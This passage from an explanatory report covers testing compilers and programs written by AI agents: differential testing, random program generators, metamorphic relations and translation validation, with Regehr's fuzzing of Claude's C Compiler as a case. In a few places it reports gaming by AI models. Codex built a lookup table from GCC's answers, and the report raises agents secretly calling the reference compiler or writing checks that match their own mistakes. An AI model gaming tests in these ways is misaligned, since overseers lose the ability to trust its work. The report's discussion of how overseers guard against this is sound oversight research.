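A program that matches its reference perfectly also has the reference's bugs. Ladybird's port had to reproduce any mistakes in the C++ version's bytecode, because correcting one would have made the comparison fail. Even mature references have bugs. McKeeman reports that Digital's testing exposed new bugs in C compilers every day, most of them in the compilers used for comparison.

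The agents must not be able to build the reference into their own program. A compiler that secretly passes its input to GCC will always agree with GCC, like the lookup table that Codex built from GCC's answers. An overseer can guard against this by running the finished program on a machine without the reference.

New features are harder to check against a second program. If the feature belongs to a published standard, as most additions to JavaScript do, another browser may already have it. When a company adds a feature to its own product, usually no other program has the same one. An overseer could switch the new feature off and compare everything else with the previous release. That might show that the agents broke something while adding the feature, but not whether the feature itself works.

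## What do randomly generated programs find that test suites miss?

Testers can use a reference compiler to check as many test programs as they have time to run, but people write test programs slowly and tend to write the kind of code they expect to see. Random program generation automatically produces an almost unlimited supply of valid test programs, including ones that combine features in ways nobody would think to try. Testers call this kind of random testing fuzzing.

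The main difficulty with C is undefined behaviour. When two compilers disagreed on a test, McKeeman's team checked it for undefined behaviour and discarded the test if they found any. But a long random program nearly always contains some, so later generators avoid it while generating the program.

### Writing programs with one right answer

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, which generates random C programs. The C standard they worked from has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several results. A Csmith program must avoid undefined behaviour, and its output must not depend on unspecified behaviour.

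Csmith starts with a single function and fills it with statements, choosing each kind from a table of probabilities. To write an assignment to an integer variable, for example, it needs an expression that produces an integer. It might choose an addition, which needs two more integers. For each of those, it can use an existing variable, create a new one, or choose another operation and repeat the process. A filter rejects anything the language forbids at that point, such as a "continue" statement outside a loop. As a result, the types match throughout, and a correct compiler will accept the program.

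Csmith checks that each new piece of code is safe before keeping it. Suppose it has just generated `p + f()`, where `p` is 1 and the function `f` changes `p` to 5 and returns 2. C lets the compiler read `p` either before or after calling `f`, so 3 and 7 are both correct results. Csmith tracks which variables each function may change, so it detects the conflict, discards the call and tries something else.

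Other dangers depend on values that aren't known until the program runs, so Csmith puts guards in the program itself. As McKeeman's team did, it replaces `a + b` with a call to a checking function. Csmith's function skips the addition if the sum won't fit. Before the program uses a number as a position in a list of ten items, it takes the remainder after division by ten, so the position can't be past the end of the list.

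When the program finishes, it combines the values of its global variables, which every function can use, into one number called a checksum and prints it. Correct compilers for the same type of processor must produce versions of the program that print the same checksum. If a miscompilation never affects a global variable, comparing checksums usually won't detect it.

### Predicting the answer

Guards surround arithmetic with extra checks, which can hide patterns that a compiler would otherwise try to optimise. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) presents a second generator that doesn't use guards. The first version of YARPGen writes programs without loops and has every variable's starting value, so it can work out each result as it writes the code. If it has written `a + b` where `a` is 2,147,483,647 and `b` is 1, the sum won't fit in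 an ordinary integer. YARPGen changes the operation to `a - b`, which gives 2,147,483,646, so the finished program contains only plain arithmetic. YARPGen puts the starting values in a separate file so that the compiler can't compute everything in advance.

YARPGen tracks every value, so it can also predict what the program should print. A tester who uses this prediction as the oracle doesn't need a second compiler. Livinskii and colleagues still compared compilers in their own study, because a stored prediction makes it harder to shorten a failing program. Deleting one statement may change the correct output and make the prediction wrong.

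### Shortening a failing program

Long programs find more bugs. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the programs that exposed the most distinct crashes averaged 81 kilobytes. Compiler developers ignore bug reports based on programs of that size, so the tester has to shorten the programs first. C-Reduce and its successor C-Vise do this automatically, much as McKeeman's script did.

Reducing a failing program can introduce undefined behaviour. Suppose the program contains the line `int x = 5;` and the reducer deletes the "= 5". The variable now has no defined value, so two correct compilers may print different numbers. If they do, the reducer keeps shrinking a program that no longer demonstrates the bug. Yang and colleagues found that the C reducers of the time introduced undefined behaviour in this way, and relied on compiler warnings, checking tools and manual work to avoid it. *Isolating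 a Free-Range Miscompilation* describes a safer routine for real software, which is to confirm with a checking tool that the failing test has no undefined behaviour before running C-Reduce.

### What Csmith found in GCC and LLVM

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 C compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. However, Csmith eventually stopped finding miscompilations in a development version of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. They spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler.

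| | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 79 | 202 |
| Compiler crashed | 50 | 136 |
| Compiler produced wrong code | 29 | 66 |
| Bug in the front end, which reads the source code | 0 | 10 |
| Bug in the middle end, which does most of the optimising | 49 | 75 |
| Bug in the back end, which produces processor instructions | 17 | 74 |
| Location not classified | 13 | 43 |

The developers fixed most of these bugs, and the GCC team classed 25 of them as serious enough to hold up a release. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

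The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs even though they ran most of the compilers' code. GCC's suite ran 75.13% of GCC's lines, and adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised this to only 75.58%. An optimisation can run correctly many times and then fail on one unusual combination of inputs. For example, GCC had a shortcut for testing whether a number divided by one constant differs from another constant. With some constants, it wrongly treated the calculation as overflowing. As a result, it evaluated `(x / -1) != 1` as false for every `x`, although the expression is true when `x` is 0. A test using more ordinary constants would run the same lines and pass.

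Differential testing can't detect mistakes that two compilers share, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong answer for a Csmith program. People had written those compilers separately, though, and two compilers written by the same model may have more mistakes in common, as the short Python programs in Valentin and colleagues' study often did.

### Fuzzing Claude's C Compiler

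CCC had done well on fixed tests, but a report later posted on its GitHub page described a small trial in which it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Yang and colleagues had run a million Csmith programs through ten releases of LLVM. The worst release miscompiled 7.5% of them and the newest 0.0002%. The comparison is rough, since 101 programs is a small sample and the settings may have differed, but CCC's 14% is very high.

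Regehr (2026), whose research group at the University of Utah produced both generators, saw the report and wanted to know how wrong the compiler was. He ran CCC in a loop on programs generated by the first version of YARPGen. Whenever CCC miscompiled a program, he shortened the program with C-Vise and asked Codex to fix the bug and add a test for it. Codex could also compare CCC with GCC and LLVM. Regehr gave it no other guidance, and he doesn't program in Rust, which CCC is written in.

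After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no miscompilations. Regehr then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs and again found none. At the rate in the GitHub report, about 28,000 of those Csmith programs would have failed. Clean runs don't prove that no miscompilation bugs are left, but the improvement is large.

The Csmith run is more informative than the YARPGen run because Codex had worked only from failures that YARPGen found. If Codex's fixes had worked only for the kind of programs YARPGen generates, Csmith would probably have exposed this. However, both generators concentrate on integer arithmetic, so Csmith was not an independent check on the rest of C.

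### One division, step by step

One of the shortened programs comes down to a single division. Leaving out the lines that turn the result into a checksum, it reads:

```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b;
b = a / (long)3;
```

The first line stores 3,357,492,005 in the variable `a`. An `unsigned` variable has 32 bits and no negative values, so it can hold whole numbers up to 4,294,967,295. An `int` also has 32 bits but uses half of its values for negative numbers, so its maximum is 2,147,483,647, which is too small for the number in `a`.

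Writing `(long)3` makes the computer divide using 64 bits, which is more than enough. The exact result is 1,119,164,001.67. C drops the fraction, and 1,119,164,001 fits in `b`, so the program should print 1119164001.

Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. To divide an `int` by 3, they usually multiply by 1,431,655,766, divide by 4,294,967,296 and drop the fraction. The second step is fast because it only removes the last 32 binary digits. Together, the two steps multiply by slightly more than one third. The excess doesn't affect the answer for small numbers (10 gives 3.33, and so 3), but it grows with the number, and the shortcut is reliable only up to the largest `int`. For the number in `a`, the excess is about 0.52, which raises the result from 1,119,164,001.67 to 1,119,164,002.19, so the answer is one too high after the fraction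 is dropped.

This seems to be what went wrong in CCC. According to Codex's summary of one of the fixes, CCC wrongly marked many unsigned numbers as small enough for an `int`, then chose a division method that works only for an `int`. Regehr does not record what CCC printed. The figure 1,119,164,002 is what the usual shortcut would give.

With this shortcut, a test would reveal the error only if it divided a number above 2,147,483,647 that leaves a remainder of 2. The program would have printed the right answer with 3,357,492,004 or 3,357,492,006. Someone writing tests by hand could easily miss the error, but a generator that tries thousands of large numbers will soon find it.

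### How serious were the bugs?

Regehr was impressed that agents could write such a capable compiler, but he considers most of its bugs the mistakes of someone who implemented C without reading the standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC, and it found perhaps one or two in Clang when Clang was very new. In production compilers, random testing mostly finds bugs in the optimisers.

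Codex's summaries support most of this. Ten of the 11 bugs involve confusion about an integer's size or whether it can be negative. But seven of the 11, including the division bug, were in parts of CCC meant to simplify code or speed it up, so the contrast with production compilers is less sharp than Regehr suggests. Established compilers have occasionally made basic mistakes with signs too. In 2011, Yang and colleagues reported that the version of GCC supplied with Ubuntu Linux could treat 1 as greater than 255 when one variable was signed and the other unsigned. Ubuntu had heavily modified that version, and the original GCC did not have the bug.

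The repairs took little effort. Regehr had not taken this for granted, because CCC might have been so specialised for its original tests that no reasonable number of changes would have made it handle other programs. He had also half expected Codex's patches to make the code steadily more chaotic. He says he doesn't know whether the fixes are good beyond appearing to work, because he didn't want to study the code. Codex went badly wrong once, when he gave it a poorly shortened program that contained undefined behaviour. He noticed and discarded the work, but an overseer who knew less about C might have accepted it.

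Later that month, Regehr (2026) wrote in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that CCC had "34 nasty miscompilation bugs" that were easy to find. He gives no source for the number, which matches neither the 11 fixes nor the 19 failing programs in the GitHub report. Several of those programs may have failed because of the same bug. The count of 11 is better supported because those fixes are documented.

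Regehr argues in the essay that CCC would not have had these bugs, whatever their exact number, if its builders had included Csmith and YARPGen in the agents' testing loop. He helped create both tools, so he has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible because Codex fixed the bugs once it had short programs that triggered them. A generator is also harder to cheat than a fixed test suite. The lookup table that Codex built in the SpecBench study would be useless against programs that are new every time.

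Agents might still tailor a compiler to the kind of program one generator produces. An overseer could guard against this by giving the agents one generator and keeping a different one for the final decision, which is roughly what Regehr did with Csmith.

### What the generators leave out

A generator tests only the parts of the language it can produce. In 2011 Csmith could not produce text strings, fractional numbers, functions that call themselves, or programs that request memory as they run. The YARPGen version that Regehr used on CCC produces no loops. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, describes a later version that targets the code that optimises loops and found 122 further bugs in various compilers.

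Both generators also write only valid programs, so they can't show that a compiler accepts invalid ones. CCC often accepts invalid programs, as the held-out tests in SpecBench showed. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* gives more examples, such as arithmetic on a whole record of several values, or two declarations of the same name where C allows only one.

Common bugs also hide rare ones. If one program in seven triggers the same bug, nearly every failure the tester sees will come from that bug, and a program that triggers a one-in-a-million bug may well trigger the common one too. Yang and colleagues therefore made the most progress with compiler teams that fixed the easy bugs quickly.

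A program generator eventually finds almost no new bugs in a particular compiler. Livinskii and colleagues attribute this to biases in the generator that keep it from exercising some parts of the compiler. After Csmith reached that point with GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more bugs in both. Their own generator, YARPGen, found 83 bugs in GCC and 62 in LLVM.

Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe a dispute between people who regard every miscompilation as a ticking bomb and people who question whether fuzzer-found bugs are worth fixing. The doubts are more reasonable when the compiler is mature and its users can tolerate an occasional fault than when a new compiler fails on one random program in seven. Even in mature compilers, some of these bugs affect users. Yang and colleagues counted eight fuzzer-found wrong-code bugs that application programmers later ran into and reported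 independently, and they included only cases where a compiler developer had explicitly marked the new report as a duplicate.

The greatest practical obstacle is writing the generator. Csmith is a 40,000-line program, and its creators tuned 80 probabilities by hand. Each input language needs its own generator. *MLIR-Smith* (Ates and Theodoridis, 2026) presents one for MLIR, a framework for building compilers that lets users define new operations. The tool has no built-in rules for these new operations, so whoever adds one must also write the code that generates it. An overseer whose agents had designed a new language would likewise have to write a generator for it.

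### Generators written by models

Models can now do some of this work. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gave a coding agent a program's source code and asked it to write a generator for that program's inputs. One target was a compiler for ChocoPy, a restricted form of Python. Part of that compiler is needed only when a program joins two lists with different types of contents, such as numbers and words. In a trial run, 822 inputs reached the point where the compiler checks for this, but only 24 joined such lists. From this feedback, the agent could see what to generate more often. The agents' generators exercised more of the code than human-written ones in six of seven Java programs, and the difference was statistically significant in four.

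That is encouraging, but it measures how much code ran, and Csmith found hundreds of bugs while barely changing that figure. A model that writes both a compiler and the generator used to test it might also get the same rule wrong in both, and the generator would then never test that rule.

Other systems use a model to steer the tests. *GapForge* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model lines of GCC or LLVM that no test has reached, together with nearby lines that tests do reach. The model infers what sort of program and which compiler settings would reach the untested lines, and writes a test. In 72 hours the tests reached 3,452 lines of GCC and 531 lines of LLVM that the official test suites had missed. They also exposed 12 failures, four of them miscompilations.

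*FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models to extract the features that triggered past compiler bugs and combine them in new programs. After 72 hours of testing, the researchers reported 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers have confirmed 106 of them. FeatureFuzz detects a bug only when the compiler crashes, so it would miss one that made the compiled program divide incorrectly.

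Generating every test with a model is slow and expensive. Maltsis and Winterer (2026) use a model only to label the parts of existing programs with their types. Their tool, Typos, then creates new programs by swapping parts of the same type. Labelling 54,720 programs in 21 languages cost about $215. In six months Typos found 128 new bugs in compilers and other software, and the software under test accepted 96% of the programs it produced.

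Acceptance by a compiler is a much weaker standard than Csmith's, because a C compiler will accept many programs with undefined behaviour. One of the GCC bugs that Typos found came from a program that reads a variable before giving it a value. The program is still good evidence of a bug, since it made GCC crash, but it would be no use for finding miscompilations, because its output could differ between correct compilers. Models have made it much easier to produce varied test programs, although *FunFuzz* (2026) warns that model-written tests can collapse into a few repetitive styles. A tester looking for silent errors in C still has to carefully avoid undefined behaviour, which is what makes Csmith and YARPGen so hard to write.

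Researchers have tried these newer tools mainly on established software. Regehr published his repaired copy of CCC and invited others to continue fuzzing it, but nobody seems to have published further fuzzing results for it, or comparable results for another compiler written by agents.

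## What can be checked when no correct answer is available?

Differential testing needs a second program to compare against, and a new language or a company's own product usually has none. Testers can still check how the program's outputs relate to one another.

For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every number x. Suppose a program estimates the sine with the formula x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. It returns 0.842 for 1 and 0.880 for π − 1. The two results should be equal, so at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell without looking up the sine of 1. A tiny difference wouldn't show an error, because computers round fractional numbers.

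Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed this as a general method. In metamorphic testing, the tester chooses a relation that must hold between a program's outputs for related inputs, and investigates any violation. If P is the program, T is a way of changing an input and R is the relation, the tester checks for many inputs x that

R(P(x), P(T(x)))

holds. In the sine example, T(x) is π − x and R is equality.

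One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest route between two places. On a large map, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from C to A. They consider a faulty program that replaces its recorded distance whenever it finds another route, even a longer one. A map with three roads is enough to expose the fault, where A to B is 1 km, B to C is 5 km, and A to C is 2 km.

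Starting from A, the program records 1 km to B and 2 km to C. It moves on to B, the nearest point, finds that C is 6 km away by that route, replaces the 2 with a 6, and returns 6 km. Starting from C, it records 2 km to A and 5 km to B. A is nearest, so it stops and returns 2 km. The two results differ, so the program has a bug.

Because the method needs no expected answers, Chen and colleagues also recommend it for software already in use. An overseer could rerun a sample of customers' route requests with the start and destination swapped, as long as the extra runs don't change stored data.

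### Deleting code that never runs

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, applied the idea to C compilers. Consider this function:

```c
int f(int n) {
    int total = n * 2;
    if (n > 100)
        total = total - 7;
    return total;
}
```

With an input of 5, the function returns 10 and never reaches the subtraction, so it must still return 10 if a tester deletes the subtraction. The two versions give different results for 200 (393 and 400), but this doesn't matter if the tester runs them only with 5. Le and colleagues call two programs P and Q equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

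Their tool, Orion, uses this as follows:

1. Compile a program without optimisation, run it on the chosen inputs, and record the output and the lines that ran.
2. Go through the statements that never ran, and randomly delete some of them.
3. Compile the new version at each optimisation level, for both 32-bit and 64-bit processors.
4. Run the results on the same inputs. If the output differs from the recorded one, the compiler probably has a bug.

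Orion made about eight new versions of each program. Deleting code that never runs can expose compiler bugs because it changes which optimisations the compiler applies. The compiler analyses even that code, since it has to produce instructions that work for every input.

One of the bugs, which the developer who fixed it called "very, very concerning", came from a program in GCC's test suite that every compiler had handled correctly. The program contained a function that checked ten values and stopped the program if any was wrong. Orion deleted some of the stop instructions, which never ran. This made the function short enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it. One optimisation then read a three-byte record as if it had four bytes. Another treated that read as undefined behaviour and left out instructions that should have filled in the record.

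In eleven months of testing, Le and colleagues found:

| | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 111 | 84 |
| Bugs confirmed as new | 79 | 68 |
| Compiler produced wrong code | 46 | 49 |
| Compiler crashed | 23 | 10 |
| Compiler hung or was unusually slow | 10 | 9 |
| Bugs fixed by March 2014 | 56 | 54 |

Almost two-thirds of the confirmed bugs Orion found were miscompilations, whereas most of the bugs Csmith had found were crashes. Orion also found about as many miscompilations in GCC as Csmith had found over several years, even though the developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith found.

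Orion needs only about 1,500 lines of code because it changes existing programs instead of writing new ones. If the original program has no undefined behaviour, deleting code that never runs can't introduce any. All but four of the 195 bug reports started from programs generated by Csmith. When Le and colleagues changed real software, they saw many inconsistencies but managed to shrink only one into a usable bug report.

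The method tests one compiler on its own, so it would suit a new language designed by agents, provided some programs in that language were available. However, it misses any mistake that affects both versions of a program equally. If CCC made the same division error when compiling the original program and the shortened one, both would print the same wrong number.

### Images with no correct version

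A shader is a small program that calculates the colour of each pixel in an image. The graphics driver on the user's computer or phone compiles the shader when an application starts to use it, so the application's developers can't test the compiled shader in advance on every device. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes how his group tested these compilers with a tool called GraphicsFuzz.

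Shading languages deliberately don't fix the precision of fractional numbers, so two drivers can draw slightly different images and both be correct. With no single right image to check against, GraphicsFuzz changes a shader in ways that shouldn't affect its image, then compares the images that the original and changed versions produce on the same device.

Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers*, describe six kinds of change. One of them inserts code that never runs, such as:

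```c
if (injSwitch.x > injSwitch.y) { return; }
```

When the shader runs, `injSwitch.x` is 0 and `injSwitch.y` is 1, so the condition is always false. The compiler can't rely on this because it doesn't have the values at compile time. Other changes add a loop that runs exactly once, or multiply a number by a value that is always 1.

GraphicsFuzz makes many such changes at random and ignores small differences between the images, which may come from rounding. If the images clearly differ, it undoes changes until undoing any more would make the difference disappear. The driver's developers then receive a familiar shader and a short addition that triggers the bug.

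The researchers tested 17 combinations of graphics processor and driver from seven companies and found bugs in all of them, more than 60 in total. Some were serious security flaws. A malicious web page could capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung Galaxy S6, and another page could crash a Windows 10 computer with an AMD processor. In a few cases the driver had miscompiled the original shader and drawn the changed versions correctly, so a person still has to work out which image is wrong.

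In 2018, Google bought the company that Donaldson had founded around GraphicsFuzz, and used the tool to improve the official tests for Vulkan, a graphics standard. If GraphicsFuzz found a bug in a driver that had passed those tests, the tests had a gap, so the team shortened the shader that exposed the bug and added it to them. An overseer could use metamorphic testing in the same way to find new held-out tests.

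### Splitting a database query

The idea also works for databases. SQL marks a missing value as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives unknown rather than true or false. For each row of a table, a condition is therefore exactly one of true, false or unknown. *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (Rigger and Su, 2020) bases a test on this rule.

Suppose a table lists three employees, and Cleo's salary is missing:

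| Employee | Salary | Is the salary above 50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60,000 | True |
| Ben | 50,000 | False |
| Cleo | NULL | Unknown |

A query with no condition should return all three rows. The tester then splits it into three queries:

| Condition added to the query | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `WHERE salary > 50000` | Ana |
| `WHERE NOT (salary > 50000)` | Ben |
| `WHERE (salary > 50000) IS NULL` | Cleo |

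Together, these queries must return the same rows as the original query. If the code for NOT wrongly turned unknown into true, the NOT query would return both Ben and Cleo. The IS NULL query would also return Cleo, for a total of four rows instead of three. The tester doesn't need to know what any of the queries should return, so a program can generate the tables and conditions at random.

The same approach works for some calculations. The highest salary in the table must equal the highest found by any of the three queries. For an average, the tester has to divide the total of the three sums by the total of the three counts, because averaging the three averages gives the wrong answer when the groups differ in size.

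Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in MySQL, SQLite, CockroachDB and other widely used databases, and developers had fixed 125 of them before publication. In 77 cases the database silently returned a wrong result, and the others were crashes and unexpected errors. Rigger (2022) reports that SQLancer, a tool that uses this relation and several others, has found more than 450 bugs in total. Wang describes a more recent case in *Bug #120087 Incorrect result with RIGHT JOIN and IS NULL predicate*, where a query in MySQL 8.0.45 returned an extra row after being split in two. MySQL lists the bug as verified.

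Databases differ in the SQL they support, so one cannot always be checked against another. The slides for *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020) quote CockroachDB's makers, who could not use Postgres to check their own database because Postgres interprets some queries slightly differently. An overseer could instead test the agent-written SQL databases in SpecBench by splitting queries, including ones that combine several features, without writing out expected results.

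### Property-based testing

Metamorphic testing is a form of property-based testing. The tester states something that should be true for every input, and a tool tries to disprove it with random inputs. When an input fails, the tool reduces it to a simpler one that still fails. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) traces the approach to QuickCheck, a Haskell tool that has inspired versions for dozens of other languages.

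A round-trip property requires that undoing an operation restores the original. For example, reversing a list twice should return the original list, and saving a document and reopening it should give the same document.

An invariant is a condition that must hold after every operation. Hughes gives the example of a search tree, which stores items under numbered keys. Keys to the left of any given key must be smaller and keys to the right must be larger, so that the program can find an item without checking them all. Adding an item, deleting one or merging two trees must preserve this order.

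Hughes warns testers not to work out the expected result by writing the function a second time. Doing so doubles the work, and the second version may repeat the original's mistakes.

The tests can have bugs of their own. Hughes planted a fault in the function that adds items to a tree, and the tests for deleting items and merging trees also failed, even though those operations were correct. The testing tool had built its random trees with the faulty function, so many of them were out of order from the start. He recommends testing the generated inputs first.

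### Wrong programs that pass every check

A correct program satisfies every valid relation, but a program can satisfy all the relations a tester has chosen and still be wrong. Suppose a function is meant to reverse a list, and the tester checks three things:

- reversing a list twice gives the original list
- the result has the same length as the original
- the result contains the same items

A function that returns the list unchanged passes all three on every possible input. Hughes points out that one ordinary test, checking that [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 2, 1], would expose it. Similarly, search tree operations that always returned an empty tree would pass a check that the tree is in order, and a graphics driver that drew every image black would pass GraphicsFuzz.

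Anyone who used these programs would notice such faults immediately, but the test can also miss more plausible ones. Suppose a database treats "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". Ben earns exactly 50,000, so he appears in the results of the first query instead of the NOT query. Together, the three queries still return Ana, Ben and Cleo once each, so the test passes. Splitting the query checks that no row goes missing or appears twice, but not that each row is in the right group.

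Adding relations rules out more wrong programs. For the list function, the tester could require that

reverse(xs + ys) = reverse(ys) + reverse(xs)

where + joins two lists. The function that changes nothing now fails, because for [1] and [2] the left side is [1, 2] and the right side is [2, 1]. If the tester also requires that a list with one item stays the same, only a correct function can satisfy both rules for every list, since any longer list can be split into single items. These two rules completely specify what the function must do, although random testing still checks them on only some lists.

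Few large programs have rules this simple. Donaldson describes metamorphic relations as "partial specifications", which is usually what an overseer gets from them. They test only some of a program's requirements, and someone has to decide which ones.

### Who chooses the relations?

Choosing relations takes knowledge of the subject. Someone testing the route finder has to know whether the map has one-way streets. If it does, the journey from A to C may really be longer than the journey back, and the relation will produce false alarms.

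In *DIRT*, Keles and Goldstein (2026) let a database's own developers write the properties. The database was Turso, which is still under development and aims to be compatible with SQLite. One property was that a deleted row should no longer appear in its table. The tests found 23 confirmed bugs, and fewer than 1% of the failures they reported were false alarms. For two versions of the testing tool SQLancer, 96.5% and 58% of reported failures were false alarms, mostly because the tools tried features Turso didn't have yet. The comparison favors the developers' approach a little, since the researchers made few changes to SQLancer. SQLancer also found some bugs that the researchers' own, narrower tests missed.

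Only three of the 23 bugs were found because a query's results broke one of the developers' properties. Comparing Turso with SQLite revealed two more. In the other 18 cases, Turso crashed, hung or gave an unexpected error. Many of the crashes came from checks the developers had put in the program to stop it when something was wrong. Random inputs can therefore find many bugs in a young program even with very simple properties, but those properties won't reveal a query that returns the wrong rows without giving an error.

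Agents that build a program may know what it is supposed to do, as human developers do, but they may also write checks that match their own mistakes, like the agent in the leap-year example. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites experiments in which language models often did this. An overseer should take at least some of the relations from the specification and hide them from the agents, as with held-out tests. An agent that knew the only check was a round trip could pass it with code that returns its input unchanged.

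One could measure the strength of a set of relations by planting faults in the program and counting how many the relations detect. Hughes did this on a small scale, comparing several kinds of property on eight faulty versions of his search tree.

It also helps to check whether different relations find the same bugs. A database can often answer a query in several ways, for instance by reading its tables in a different order, and the result should be the same. Ba and Rigger (2024), in *Keep It Simple*, compared this relation with two older ones. One splits a query in three, and the other compares the number of rows a condition selects with the number found by evaluating the condition on every row. The older relations could not detect 81% of the bugs that the new one found, and the new one missed 86% of the bugs that they had found. An overseer whose tests have stopped finding bugs may therefore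 learn more by adding a different relation than by running millions more inputs through the same one. Ba and Rigger needed fewer than 100 lines of code to add theirs to each database.

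## Can each translation be proved correct without trusting the translator?

Metamorphic relations usually cover only part of what a program must do. A translated program has a fuller specification, because it should behave as the original does. It may therefore be possible to prove a translation correct for every input, not just the ones a tester tries.

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each run of a compiler instead of proving that the compiler never makes a mistake. They considered such a proof extremely complex, and pointed out that even a small change to the compiler means redoing it, which discourages people from improving the compiler. In their method, an analyser compares the source program with its translation after each run and produces either a proof that the translation is faithful or a counterexample, a case in which the two programs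 behave differently. A second, much simpler program then checks the proof. Their validator checked translations into C from SIGNAL, a language for systems that continually react to their surroundings.

This check doesn't depend on how the translator works, so it suits coding agents as well as compilers, even though nobody can prove in advance that a language model always translates correctly. When an agent reworks a program until it passes a test suite, the pass becomes weaker evidence that the program is correct. But a wrong translation has no valid proof, however many attempts the agent makes. The agent might still stumble on a fault in the checker that lets an invalid proof through.

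### What counts as a faithful translation?

A translated program doesn't have to match the original in every case. Let B(P) be the set of all behaviours that a program P may show. The translated program T refines the original S if

B(T) ⊆ B(S)

which means that everything T can do is something S allows. If S has undefined behaviour on some input, it allows anything there. A translation may therefore settle what the original leaves open, but it can't leave open what the original settles.

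In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that divides x by y. A translation that returns 8888 when y is 0, and otherwise divides, is valid because division by zero is undefined in the original. The reverse translation is invalid because it replaces a defined result, 8888, with undefined behavior.

If S allows only one result for each input on which it is defined, refinement fails exactly when there is an input x such that

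S is defined on x, and either T is undefined on x or T(x) ≠ S(x)

A validator can pass this condition to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver treats a 32-bit number as 32 unknown bits and analyzes how each instruction combines them, so it doesn't have to try all 4,294,967,296 values. Any solution it finds is a counterexample. If it proves there is no solution, the translation is correct for every input.

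Suppose a compiler replaces `x * 2` with an instruction that shifts the bits of `x` one place to the left. This turns 0110, which is 6, into 1100, which is 12. For unsigned integers, both operations drop any bit that no longer fits, so they always give the same result. For signed integers, the shift is correct whenever the result fits, and the multiplication is undefined when it doesn't. The solver finds no counterexample in either case. It would find one if the compiler replaced signed division by 8 with the usual right shift, which is wrong for some negative numbers.

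Now suppose the compiler replaces `x + 1 > x` with "true". Only the largest possible `x` can cause trouble:

| | Signed `int` | `unsigned` |
|---|---|---|
| Largest `x` | 2,147,483,647 | 4,294,967,295 |
| `x + 1` | Undefined | 0 |
| Result of the original | Anything is allowed | False |
| Result of the translation | True | True |
| Is the replacement valid? | Yes | No |

A refinement check therefore accepts the signed version, on which differential testing can raise a false alarm, and rejects the unsigned one.

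The same kind of check could have exposed CCC's division bug without random programs. If CCC used the common shortcut for dividing by 3, a solver could have returned 2,147,483,648 as a counterexample. The shortcut gives 715,827,883 for that number, which is one too high.

### Checking GCC and LLVM

Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, built a validator for GCC that needed no changes to the compiler. GCC optimises a program in a series of passes, and the validator compares the program before and after each one. It guesses which points in the two versions correspond, then works out what must be equal at those points for the versions to behave alike. Necula ran it while GCC compiled the Linux kernel and GCC's own source, more than 8,500 functions in total. The validator did not cover the first stage of compilation, which reads the C code, or the last, which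 produces processor instructions.

Checking a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. False alarms were rare for most optimisations, but for some they affected about 10% of functions. The validator detected two known bugs in an older version of GCC, one in loop unrolling, an optimisation that copies the body of a loop several times. In that case it also raised three false alarms on a 100-line program. Necula accepted that nobody would use the validator in practice until it raised fewer false alarms.

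Avoiding false alarms was a central aim of *Alive2*, a validator for LLVM by Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), including Regehr, who later tested CCC. Alive2 uses the Z3 solver to compare functions in LLVM's intermediate language, the form in which LLVM optimises programs. When it can't model a feature exactly, it reports an error only if the error doesn't depend on that feature.

To keep the solver's task manageable, Alive2 examines loops only up to a chosen number of iterations, so it misses errors that appear only in later ones. Some optimisations need a high limit. For example, if an optimisation combines 32 iterations of a loop into one, Alive2 must examine 64 iterations of the original to cover two of the new version.

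Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests. It reported 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests meant to fail. The researchers reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. LLVM had been passing these tests, but many check very little. A test for turning division into a shift might check only that the output contains a shift instruction, whereas Alive2 checks whether the output is right for every input.

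They also tried Alive2 on five applications of between 5,000 and 141,000 lines, the largest of them the database SQLite. Adding up their results for cases where LLVM had changed a function gives:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Solver ran out of time | 5,472 | 23% |
| Solver ran out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Code used a feature Alive2 didn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

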